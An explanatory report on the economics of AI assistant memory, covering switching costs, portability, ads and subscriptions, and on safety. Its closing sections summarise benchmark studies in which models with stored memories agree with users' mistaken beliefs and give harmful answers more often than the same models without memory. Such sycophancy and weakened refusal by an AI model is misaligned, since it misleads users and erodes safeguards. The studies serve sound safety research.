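
The tool would change her decision if it saved her more than $16, or 40% of what she would lose. A patient user might switch even without a tool, because at $2 a month the gain would exceed $40 after 20 months.

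Her memories also benefit the company. The first column shows that it could raise its price by a little over a dollar a month, or let the product get worse by an equivalent amount, and she would still be better off staying. Switching costs interest economists so much because they protect the company a customer already uses, even though the context she would lose by leaving is worth nothing to a rival.

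The $40 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for an assistant. The trials give some reason to think it is small for most people, because memory barely changed users' ratings. But those memories were only days or weeks old. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a theory to be tested, that leaving gets harder over years as people confide their routines and relationship struggles, until it is psychologically hard as well as inconvenient. This seems most plausible for heavy users and people with AI companions, and much less so for people who use an assistant only for simple tasks such as converting units.

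*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and the personalization built on it among the things that keep customers with American AI companies, but predicts that customers will leave anyway if the gap in price and performance becomes large enough. It cites an estimate that moving suitable work to open models, whose weights anyone can download, would save customers about $25 billion a year. Customers forgo that saving partly to avoid the trouble of moving and partly because they are paying for reliability.

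### Do switching costs make a market less competitive?

The standard theory comes largely from the economist Paul Klemperer. As *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarizes it, a company gains power over customers who would find it hard to leave once they have joined, so it invests in new customers first and profits from them later. A supplier might sell printers cheaply and charge a lot for ink. An AI company could offer a generous free plan with memory, then raise prices, show more advertising or put less effort into quality.

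Switching costs don't necessarily leave customers worse off over their whole time with a company. If companies know that a new user will be profitable later, they will compete for her now, and she may receive much of that future profit up front through low prices or free features. In a 2007 survey, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer accepted that this early competition can be fierce enough to make up for what customers lose later, but they concluded that switching costs more often weaken competition and favor companies that are already large.

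*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, a 2009 paper by Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi, found that switching costs of a realistic size lowered prices in simulations rather than raised them. The simulations used a model of companies setting prices over time, fitted to purchases of groceries such as orange juice and margarine, where shoppers tend to stick with the brand they bought last. A company that charges everyone the same price can't charge loyal customers more without putting off new ones, and in these markets the incentive to attract new customers was stronger.

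Like grocery shoppers, ChatGPT's old and new subscribers see the same prices. But unlike a carton of juice, an assistant with memory can become more valuable to a customer the longer she uses it. Companies also have a strong reason to court new users while millions of people are still choosing their first assistant, and that reason weakens once most people have chosen.

Toll-free telephone numbers are a real example of how switching costs affect prices. Until May 1993, an American business that moved its 800 number service from AT&T to a competitor had to give up the number and replace any advertising that showed it. A federal rule then let businesses keep their numbers when they switched. Brian Viard studied AT&T's contracts before and after the change in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) and found that the company's margins on toll-free service fell. In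 that market, letting businesses keep their numbers lowered prices even for those that stayed with AT&T.

A phone number works exactly as well with the new carrier as with the old one. An assistant's memory may not.

### Moving memories to a rival

Anthropic and Google both offer tools for importing memories from competitors. In *Make the switch*, the March announcement of Gemini's import tools, Sanglaji (2026) wrote that "starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel daunting". Google evidently thinks memories held elsewhere are keeping some people away from Gemini.

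The tools for moving memories between assistants are simple. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, a user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into her old assistant. The prompt is a request to list every memory the assistant has of her, in her own words where possible, without summarizing or leaving anything out. She then pastes the answer into Claude, which picks out the key information and saves it as separate entries. Gemini's memory import works much the same way.

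This method depends on the old assistant giving a complete answer, which the user can't easily check. Anthropic's prompt asks the assistant to confirm whether the list is complete, but a model that has missed something may well miss it again. Anthropic also calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who had told ChatGPT about her divorce and her daughter's interest in jellyfish might have to add both by hand. Exporting memories from Claude is about as easy as importing them, since a user can read them in her settings or ask Claude to write them out word for word.

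Gemini can also import a user's whole chat history. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users request an export from ChatGPT or Claude, which can take up to a day, and upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes. They can then search their old conversations in Gemini and continue them. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, so an easier switch may mean giving a second company years of conversations.

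There is good reason to move the full history, not only the notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when one model relies on memories that another model wrote. They had two small open models turn each of 48 artificial histories into notes, then asked 160 questions about each history. When the models used each other's notes instead of their own, one model's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and the other's fell by about 13.

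The likely reason is that one model's notes were more complete. In an earlier check, Alibaba's Qwen kept about 86% of the required evidence in its notes and Meta's Llama kept about 65%. A user who switches away from the model with more complete notes may therefore lose nothing, while someone switching the other way inherits the gaps. Most of the errors came from facts missing from the notes, which rewriting the notes couldn't restore. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes without the original history, they did not reach 90% of normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the history available, they succeeded in 34 of 48 in one direction. These were small models and made-up histories, so the percentages won't carry over to ChatGPT and Claude, but no model can recover a missing fact from the notes alone.

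In the earlier example, a pasted list of memories probably saves a typical user well over 40% of what she would lose, because names, diets and preferences are short and easy to copy. A ZIP file saves more. Neither transfers her connections to email, calendars and other apps, which she has to authorize again. No company has published figures on how many people use these tools or whether those people would have switched anyway.

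### Portability law

European law gives people the right to ask one provider for their data and move it to another. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) traces this right through the GDPR, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act. Article 20 of the GDPR, the most general version, requires a company to hand over personal data in a common, machine-readable format.

Article 20 covers data a person has "provided" to the company, and guidance from European data protection authorities excludes conclusions the company has drawn. A user's own messages clearly count, but it is less clear whether the assistant's notes do. Some of the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues studied were inferences, which a strict reading could exclude, and the newer running summaries mix inferences with what the user actually said. Article 20 also doesn't require a rival to accept or use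 the data.

Fenwick and colleagues argue that these laws still favor the companies that hold the data, because moving a copy from one company to another leaves the user dependent on both. They would prefer each person to keep their data in a space they control and let services access it there. One of them co-founded Prifina, a personal data company, so he has a stake in that proposal. But their criticism of the laws doesn't depend on his stake, since a right to request a file helps only people who know about it, wait for the file and have somewhere to put it.

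Gemini's import tools supply the last of these, but at launch Google didn't offer them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. So for a time, the people with the strongest legal right to export their ChatGPT history couldn't use Google's tool to import it into Gemini. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later announced the tools for British users. In its original launch post, Google didn't explain why it had left these regions out. Privacy law may have been the reason, in which case one part of European data law was making another part less useful.

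### Could AI agents do the moving?

If the main obstacle to switching is effort, AI agents may remove it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that people stay with a bank or payroll provider mostly because leaving is a hassle. Someone has to move records, update payments and check that nothing broke. An agent can do all of this, including the checking, because it is easy to tell whether a payment went through. They expect the cost of switching to fall toward zero.

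To move a user to a new assistant, an agent could request an export from the old one, load it into the new one, ask both the same twenty questions and fill in whatever the new one didn't know. Users might not need to move anything if they kept their own data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes people doing this and letting an agent of their choice use the data, eventually on their own devices. The paper acknowledges that most people today may be unwilling to download their data and pay for the computing, but treats these as engineering problems that will shrink.

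As an important exception, Catalini and colleagues argue that lock-in survives where it rests on "proprietary context that cannot be exported", such as a history of interactions that a company uses to train a better model. Today's assistant memory is mostly text, which anyone can copy. If companies began storing what they know about a user in a form that only their own models could read, or adjusting the model itself to each person, an agent could move much less of it to another service.

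Companies could also make the text harder to reach. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that as AI models get cheaper, profit moves to the things around them, and that hosted memory services can make it harder to leave even as the price of using a model falls. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) adds that whose interests an agent serves depends on who controls it. OpenAI has no commercial reason to have its agent suggest Gemini, and the more errands the agent handles, the more a user would have to set up again elsewhere.

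An independent agent would need access to the old assistant, and that assistant's company could try to block it with rate limits or terms of service. Catalini and colleagues doubt that blocking would work for long, because an agent can click and scroll much as a person does. They think the outcome will depend on how the law classifies the agent. If an agent acting for a user counts as the user, the company could hardly refuse it an export that the user is entitled to request. If it counts as a bot, the company can block it, citing security.

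## How does memory make money?

The trials of memory were too small to detect a slight effect on retention, but a slight effect could be worth a great deal to a company with millions of subscribers. Memory could also lead people to buy a more expensive plan, help a company choose advertisements, or make a business customer more likely to renew. Companies publish revenue totals for some of these activities, but none appears to have published a figure for memory alone.

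### Subscriptions

OpenAI uses early access to new memory features and extra memory capacity to sell its Plus and Pro subscriptions. These plans also include higher usage limits and no advertising, so their price doesn't show how much subscribers would pay for memory alone. To estimate memory's effect on sales, OpenAI could offer random groups of free users plans that differ only in the amount of memory and compare how many users in each group subscribe.

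Competition limits what any company can charge for memory. Claude and Gemini both offer it on their free plans, so OpenAI would have trouble charging for basic memory, but it can still sell a larger or better version.

Memory may earn more by keeping subscribers than by attracting them. Companies estimate this kind of benefit with lifetime value, the total margin they expect from a customer before she leaves. Suppose a subscriber brings in $10 a month after the cost of serving her, and 4% of subscribers cancel each month. These numbers are illustrative. The company earns $10 in the first month. In the second it has a 96% chance of still having her, so it expects $9.60, then about $9.22 in the third, and so on. If *m* is the monthly margin and *c* is monthly churn, the sum is:

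lifetime value = m + m(1 − c) + m(1 − c)² + … = m / c

At 4% churn, a subscriber is worth $10 / 0.04, or $250. If memory reduced churn to 3.5%, that would rise to about $286, or 14% more.

| Illustrative case | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Average stay | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | $10.00 | 4% | 25 months | $250 |
| With memory, at no extra cost | $10.00 | 3.5% | About 29 months | About $286 |
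| With memory that costs $1.25 a month | $8.75 | 3.5% | About 29 months | $250 |

In the last row, the cost of running memory cancels the gain. A company with these numbers would profit from offering memory if it cost less than $1.25 per subscriber per month. This is one reason OpenAI's fivefold saving on computing power for free users matters commercially. With a million subscribers and no extra cost, the gain would be about $36 million, spread over several years.

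A reasonable guess for ChatGPT's churn is 4% a month. YipitData's six-month retention rate for people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude implies that about 3.6% leave each month, which is probably a slight underestimate.

The formula assumes that churn stays the same however long someone has subscribed. In most subscription businesses, new customers are the most likely to leave, and they are also the customers an assistant has stored the least about. Memory may therefore do little to prevent cancellations in the months when most of them happen. The formula also treats a dollar in three years as equal to a dollar today. If the company discounts future income by 1% a month, the two lifetime values fall to about $202 and $224, and the gain shrinks from $36 to $22.

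A company could measure a change this small, but academics would struggle to. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in monthly churn from 4% to 3.5% within one month would take about 23,000 subscribers in each group. The largest trial of chatbot memory described earlier recruited about 2,000 people in total. OpenAI could run a large enough test on a small fraction of its subscribers, so it may know that memory pays for itself even though the public trials found almost no effect.

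### Companion apps

Memory should be easier to sell in companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, because people expect a friend to remember them. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, sells a subscription called c.ai+ for $9.99 a month in the United States and has advertised better memory as one of its benefits. Some subscribers may be paying for other benefits, such as faster replies.

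Replika, which gives each user a single companion, has relied less on charging for memory. Its Pro plan cost about $70 a year in 2023, and its main attractions were romantic conversation and voice calls. Free users' companions also stored facts about them. Replika may have decided that it would earn more by using memory to build attachment to the free product, which would then lead people to pay for romance, but memory may equally have cost too little to provide to be worth charging for. Both apps have changed their subscription plans, and neither price shows what customers would pay for memory by itself.

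### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The ads are labeled and appear below the assistant's replies, only for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI therefore earns money from Go subscribers through both subscription fees and ads. By October 21, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

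In an example from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone planning a potluck gets a list of tips, followed by a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), to find ads, software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to search for ads with similar meanings. Separately, a language model that OpenAI has trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system then holds an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). If several ads are eligible, their order depends on their relevance and the advertisers' bids.

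This happens outside the model that writes the reply. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad beneath its reply. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' chats or memories.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may "use memories and reference recent chats when selecting an ad" if the user has turned on both memory and ad personalization. Another setting, "Past chats and memory", lets users exclude this data while keeping other kinds of ad personalization.

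| Settings or plan | What ChatGPT can use to choose an ad |
|---|---|
| "Personalize ads" on, "Past chats and memory" on | The current chat, past chats, memories and how the user has responded to earlier ads |
| "Personalize ads" on, "Past chats and memory" off | The current chat and how the user has responded to earlier ads |
| "Personalize ads" off | The current chat |
| Temporary Chat | No ads |
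| Free plan with ads turned off | No ads, but fewer messages and fewer tools |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | No ads |

General location and language can also affect which ads people see. OpenAI explains how to turn personalization off, which suggests that it starts on, but does not state the default in its help article. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

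Memory could also affect an ad indirectly. When ad personalization is on, the signals OpenAI lists include the current chat, "including personalized model responses". If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and answers her question about dinner with a lentil recipe, an ad system that reads the reply can offer her meatless groceries without checking what ChatGPT remembers about her. OpenAI promises not to use memory for ads when the "Past chats and memory" setting is off, but it doesn't say whether that also excludes replies shaped by memory.

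OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but that rule doesn't establish whether a stored note about a user's diabetes could affect the ad they see in a chat about lunch. OpenAI may have a separate rule for this, and it promised protections against narrow targeting in its 2026 launch post, but the public help article covers only where ads appear and what information advertisers receive.

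### What ChatGPT's ads earn

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ChatGPT's ads had reached "$1 billion in annualized revenue run rate" less than 200 days after they launched. A run rate projects recent revenue over a year, so OpenAI had not earned $1 billion from ads. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, which makes the run rate roughly a dollar per user per year. The amount per person who could see ads was higher, since subscribers to the more expensive plans saw none and ads had not yet reached every country.

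EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer. The higher figure may not last, because retailers spend heavily on ads around that date.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion in early October, and Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* gave about the same figure for the end of November. At the pre-holiday rate, ads brought in about $2 billion a year, or about 4% of the total. If, again for illustration, access to memories made ChatGPT's ads earn 10% more than they otherwise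 would, memory would account for about $180 million of that $2 billion, or less than half a percent of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's free users far outnumber its subscribers, and advertising is the most direct way to earn money from people who will never subscribe. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (June 2026) predicted that going public would put pressure on OpenAI to make more money from its new ad system. The company began extending dreaming to free users that summer, about four months after it started testing ads on them. OpenAI attributed the timing to cheaper computing, which is enough to explain it, but better memories of free users are also worth more to a company that can use them to choose ads.

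Advertisers' early results are mixed, and they don't isolate the effect of memory. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before the $1 billion announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes more encouraging results that OpenAI published in October. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to a ChatGPT ad than its average for paid search, though some of those customers may have been about to join anyway. A test for the wellness brand Dose was designed to count only purchases that the ads had caused, and 67% of the purchases it counted came from new customers.

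OpenAI presumably chose to publicize good results, and these brands may not be typical. OpenAI could measure what memory contributes with an A/B test, which is routine for an advertising company. It would randomly exclude memories from ad selection for some users who allow personalized ads, then compare purchases and revenue between those users and the rest of the group. Comparing European and American ad revenue would be a much worse test. Memory played no part in European ads at first, but prices and shopping habits also differ between the two markets.

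### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta can profit from what people tell its assistant without showing an ad in the chat. In October 2025 it announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize posts and ads across its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Users could adjust their general ad preferences but could not opt out of this use of their chats. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects to choose ads. At launch the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

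An ad profile differs from assistant memory, because Meta could add "hiking" to someone's ad profile even if the assistant forgot the conversation immediately. Memory would make the profile more valuable only if it led people to use the assistant more or tell it more. Google DeepMind's trial found only weak evidence that memory leads people to disclose more.

Meta has far more money at stake. It earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, nearly all of its revenue. A 1% increase from AI chats would have been worth about $1.6 billion a year, more than the run rate of all ChatGPT ads in August 2026. Meta's 2024 ad revenue was about $48 for each of its roughly 3.35 billion daily users. ChatGPT's pre-holiday ad run rate was less than $2 for each weekly user, though weekly users include people who open the app only occasionally.

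Meta doesn't appear to have published how much AI chats add to its ad revenue. A 1% gain may be optimistic, since Meta already knows which posts people linger on, which accounts they follow and what many of them buy. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots may already follow hiking accounts. Chats should help most when they reveal a need that the person's other activity hasn't yet shown, such as after a first baby or a move to another city.

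### Business customers

Businesses usually sign contracts for a year or more, so memory affects the provider's revenue from them mainly at renewal. During the contract, an assistant can build up knowledge of a company's house style, its clients, its past projects and how each employee likes to work. To win the customer, a rival has to replace that knowledge as well as offer a good price.

Suppose a company with 200 employees pays $30 a month per employee for an AI assistant, or $72,000 a year, and a rival offers the same service for 20% less. Switching would save $14,400 a year. But if each employee needed two hours to set up the new assistant, at $50 an hour, switching would also cost $20,000 in working time. The company would stay if the rival guaranteed the discount for only one year, but switch if it guaranteed the discount for two, because the savings would then total $28,800.

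Businesses can protect themselves against this kind of lock-in better than individuals can. Much of their context is in documents and databases that they control, and a new assistant can connect to the same ones. A large customer can also demand export rights before it signs. The hardest context to move is what employees have taught the assistant through months of corrections, because it may not be written down anywhere else. In a memo to OpenAI's staff, Denise Dresser praised integration for making the company harder to replace, which suggests that OpenAI expects the difficulty of switching to affect renewals.

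Storing customers' information can also reduce a company's sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention issues with Claude Fable among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. These issues concern the model in general, not the memory feature. But a law firm or hospital that worries about how long Anthropic keeps its prompts will probably also worry about a permanent summary of its work.

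Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous one, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Those figures don't separate memory from everything else Anthropic sells, and a change in total revenue wouldn't help much in estimating memory's value. OpenAI released new flagship models on November 17, and its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of the month. If a new model can have no visible effect on total revenue within two weeks, the same could easily be true of an improvement to memory.

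Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty lets its directors accept a less profitable version of memory for the sake of users, but it is too general to determine how much profit they should give up.

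### What personalization was worth on older platforms

Nobody has published the value of assistant memory, so the best available measurements come from older products that personalize what people see. The most famous is in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), where Netflix executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt estimated that personalization and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year. That was roughly 15% of its 2015 revenue of about $6.8 billion. They explained that years of improvements had reduced monthly churn by several percentage points, which raised the lifetime value of each subscriber and meant Netflix had fewer lost subscribers to replace.

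The executives did not show how they reached $1 billion, and they had spent years building the system they were valuing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), by Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, some of whom worked at Netflix, reports a smaller and better documented effect, on viewing instead of revenue. It models what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with simpler ones. Recommending whatever was popular would reduce viewing by about 12%. Switching to an older method of personalization, which infers tastes from patterns in what people have watched, would reduce viewing by only about 4%, so by this estimate fairly simple personalization captures most of the benefit.

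Similarly, a short list of saved facts may provide most of the commercial value of an assistant's memory, with an elaborate system such as dreaming adding a smaller amount. Otherwise, Netflix is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Its customers open the app without having said what they want and choose from thousands of titles, whereas ChatGPT's users usually begin by typing what they want. An assistant without memory still has the current chat, so removing memory takes away a smaller share of the relevant information than removing Netflix's recommendations would.

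*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting users, chosen at random, had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The others kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks for each person. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram.

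That is a much larger effect than anyone has found for assistant memory, and the experiment lasted long enough for people's habits to change. But ranking determines nearly everything a person sees on Facebook, while memory changes only some of an assistant's replies. Extra time is also worth less to AI companies than to Facebook. Facebook can show more ads to someone who scrolls for another ten minutes, and displaying the extra posts costs it almost nothing. When a Plus subscriber chats for another ten minutes, OpenAI earns no ad revenue and pays for more computing power. OpenAI does earn more when free users see more ads, although it says it does not optimize for time spent.

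Studies of advertising bear more directly on whether memories make ads more profitable. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler) reports an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally uses data from advertisers' own websites and apps to show ads to the people most likely to buy. For a small share of users, the experiment instead had Meta show ads to people likely to click, which it can predict without that data. The researchers estimated that losing the data would raise the typical advertiser's cost of gaining a new customer by about a third.

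Meta lost some of this data after Apple began requiring iPhone apps in 2021 to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. David Wehner, then Meta's chief financial officer, predicted that Apple's changes would reduce the company's 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. If his estimate was right, Meta lost roughly 8% of the revenue it would otherwise have had that year. Meta had been publicly fighting Apple's policy, so it had some reason to emphasize the damage.

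Estimates from other websites vary widely. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting sold for 52% less than ads shown to comparable users. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied a large American media company in 2019 and found that it earned only about 4% more from an ad when the visitor's cookie, a small file that lets advertisers recognize a browser, was available. The two studies used different data and covered different sellers, so the value of personal data evidently depends heavily on where the ad appears and what else the advertiser knows.

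In ChatGPT, the advertiser's system already has the user's latest question. Search engines have made large profits from that kind of information, since someone who types "waterproof hiking boots" reveals more about her next purchase than most profiles could. OpenAI makes the same argument to advertisers, writing that "People come to ChatGPT with clear goals." In chats about buying something, memory would mostly add details, such as the user's shoe size or budget. It could make more difference in a chat about homework or a poem, which gives little clue to what she might buy.

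Outside data also gave Meta a record of who went on to buy, which assistant memory usually lacks. An ad system can learn from those records whom to show an ad to next time. OpenAI is collecting similar information, and has made it easier for advertisers to send sales data to ChatGPT's ad system through companies such as LiveRamp. The one-third reduction in the cost of finding a customer is therefore a better guide to what those sales records might be worth to OpenAI than to the value of a saved note that someone likes hiking.

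## Is an assistant with memory less safe than the same model without it?

Stored notes may earn a company money, but they also change how its model behaves, and most published tests suggest the change is for the worse. Models with memory agreed with users' mistakes more often and refused harmful requests less often than the same models without it. Memory can also prevent harm, for example by letting an assistant take a user's allergy into account, but the systems in these tests often failed to use such facts when they mattered. None of the experiments used the memory systems built into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the results show how memory can affect a model's answers, but not how often it does so in those products.

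### How a remembered belief changes an answer

Developers test many safeguards by sending a model a request on its own. With memory on, the model also receives stored text about the user, and a safeguard that works on the request alone may fail on the longer input.

Suppose a user asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space. Without memory, the model answers that they can't with the naked eye. But a month earlier, while planning a holiday, she mentioned learning at school that they could. With memory, the software adds that remark to the model's input. The model may treat the remark as evidence, or go along with it, and tell her that the Wall is visible. Her question was neutral, and she may have forgotten giving an opinion.

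This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Great Wall example, tested three models on factual questions with and without a mistaken memory. All three were less accurate with the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56% to 40%, and the share of its answers that matched the user's mistake rose from 24% to 52%.

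A stored mistake can affect every later answer on the subject. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way, and that developers should test long sequences of conversations as well as single replies. Their paper offers no new measurements, but several recent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) provide some.

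### PersistBench

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 models for two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. The "Half Moon Bay" sign that ChatGPT added to Simon Willison's picture of his dog is a mild example. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to side with the user on a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer.

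The median model failed on 53% of the leakage samples and nearly 98% of the sycophancy samples (97% in the paper's summary). These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for cases that make models fail. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write pairs, each consisting of a few memories and a question. Three models answered, and another model scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The software then repeatedly wrote and tested variations on the pairs that had caused the worst failures. The researchers tried the most effective pairs on three more models, added irrelevant memories so that each list had between 4 and 16, and checked every pair by hand for realism.

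The scoring raises the rates further. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and the researchers counted the question as a failure if any of the three answers was bad, reasoning that a single bad answer can do harm. A 53% failure rate under this rule could mean that as few as 18% of the individual answers were bad, if only one answer failed each time, or as many as 53%, if all three did.

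PersistBench tests models only on cases that have produced failures before, so it can show which models do better but not how often any of them would fail in ordinary use. The researchers write that their sycophancy samples approximate the risk in real use. That is hard to accept, because they selected those samples for producing failures. Measuring the real frequency would take a random sample of users' conversations, with the memories that were in place at the time.

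The benchmark gives good evidence that memories cause many of the failures. Randomly swapping memories between samples reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, depending on the model, and switching memories off substantially reduced sycophancy. When people ranked eight of the models, their ranking largely matched the automatic one.

| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use a helpful memory |
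|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The last column comes from 100 extra samples in which the model was supposed to use a memory. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were among the best at this, yet they failed every sycophancy sample. A company that tested only whether its model recalls and applies stored memories would rate both highly. GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures of the two harmful kinds, but it failed to use helpful memories more often than the median model. GPT-5.2 is now about a year old, so newer models may do better on all three measures.

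### Requests that a model should refuse

Memory can also weaken refusals, even when everything in it is true and harmless. Guo, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called PS-Bench to measure this in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026). They gave five models the chat histories of ten fictional people, who talked about their work, hobbies and plans. They then sent each model the same harmful requests, taken from existing safety tests, with and without memory. Five memory systems chose what to store and supplied three memories per request. An automatic detector decided whether each answer was harmful.

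| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems | With Mem0, a system that stores abstract notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 21.4% |

Every memory system made every model less safe. The smallest increase in the failure rate was about 16% in relative terms, and the largest more than tripled the rate. Unlike PersistBench, PS-Bench directly compares models with and without memory on requests that the researchers did not select for failing with memory, so the difference is better evidence of memory's effect. The rates still depend on which harmful requests the test included, and most users never send any.

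Guo and colleagues conclude that systems with detailed memories lose more safety than systems with abstract ones. Mem0, which condenses conversations into general notes, reduced safety the least in four of the five models. The exception, GPT-4o, was safest with A-Mem, which stores detailed episodes. The five memory systems also differ in how they search and what they save, so the level of detail is a plausible but unproven explanation.

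The subject of the memories mattered too. When the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, GPT-4o's failures rose mainly on harmful requests related to that theme. On unrelated requests they stayed about the same or fell, so the extra length of the input probably does not explain the whole effect. The researchers think a related memory makes a request's purpose look innocent. They found some support for this in Qwen3-8B, whose internal activity on harmful requests was more like its activity on harmless ones when memories were included. But that analysis covers one small model and does not prove that this shift caused the harmful answers.

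### Does real context make models more sycophantic?

Both benchmarks used artificial memories, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

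Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile condensed from a student's conversations raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 33 points from 36%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rose by 16 points from 73%. The profile didn't significantly change the rate for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1, so the increase isn't inevitable.

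The complete conversations had much less effect than the profiles made from them, raising sycophancy by only 12 points in Gemini, 4 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 in Claude. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information about the student. If they are right, a developer could remove much of the sycophancy by rewording the instruction, without deleting any memories. In Llama, however, the complete conversations raised sycophancy by 25 points. Conversations unrelated to the student raised it by 15, which suggests that a long input can cause some sycophancy by itself.

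Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, found another reason why condensed memories can be worse than full conversations. Their paper, *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems. In the simulated conversations, a user expresses a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality, and an assistant replies. Later the user asks a question to which that view would give the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

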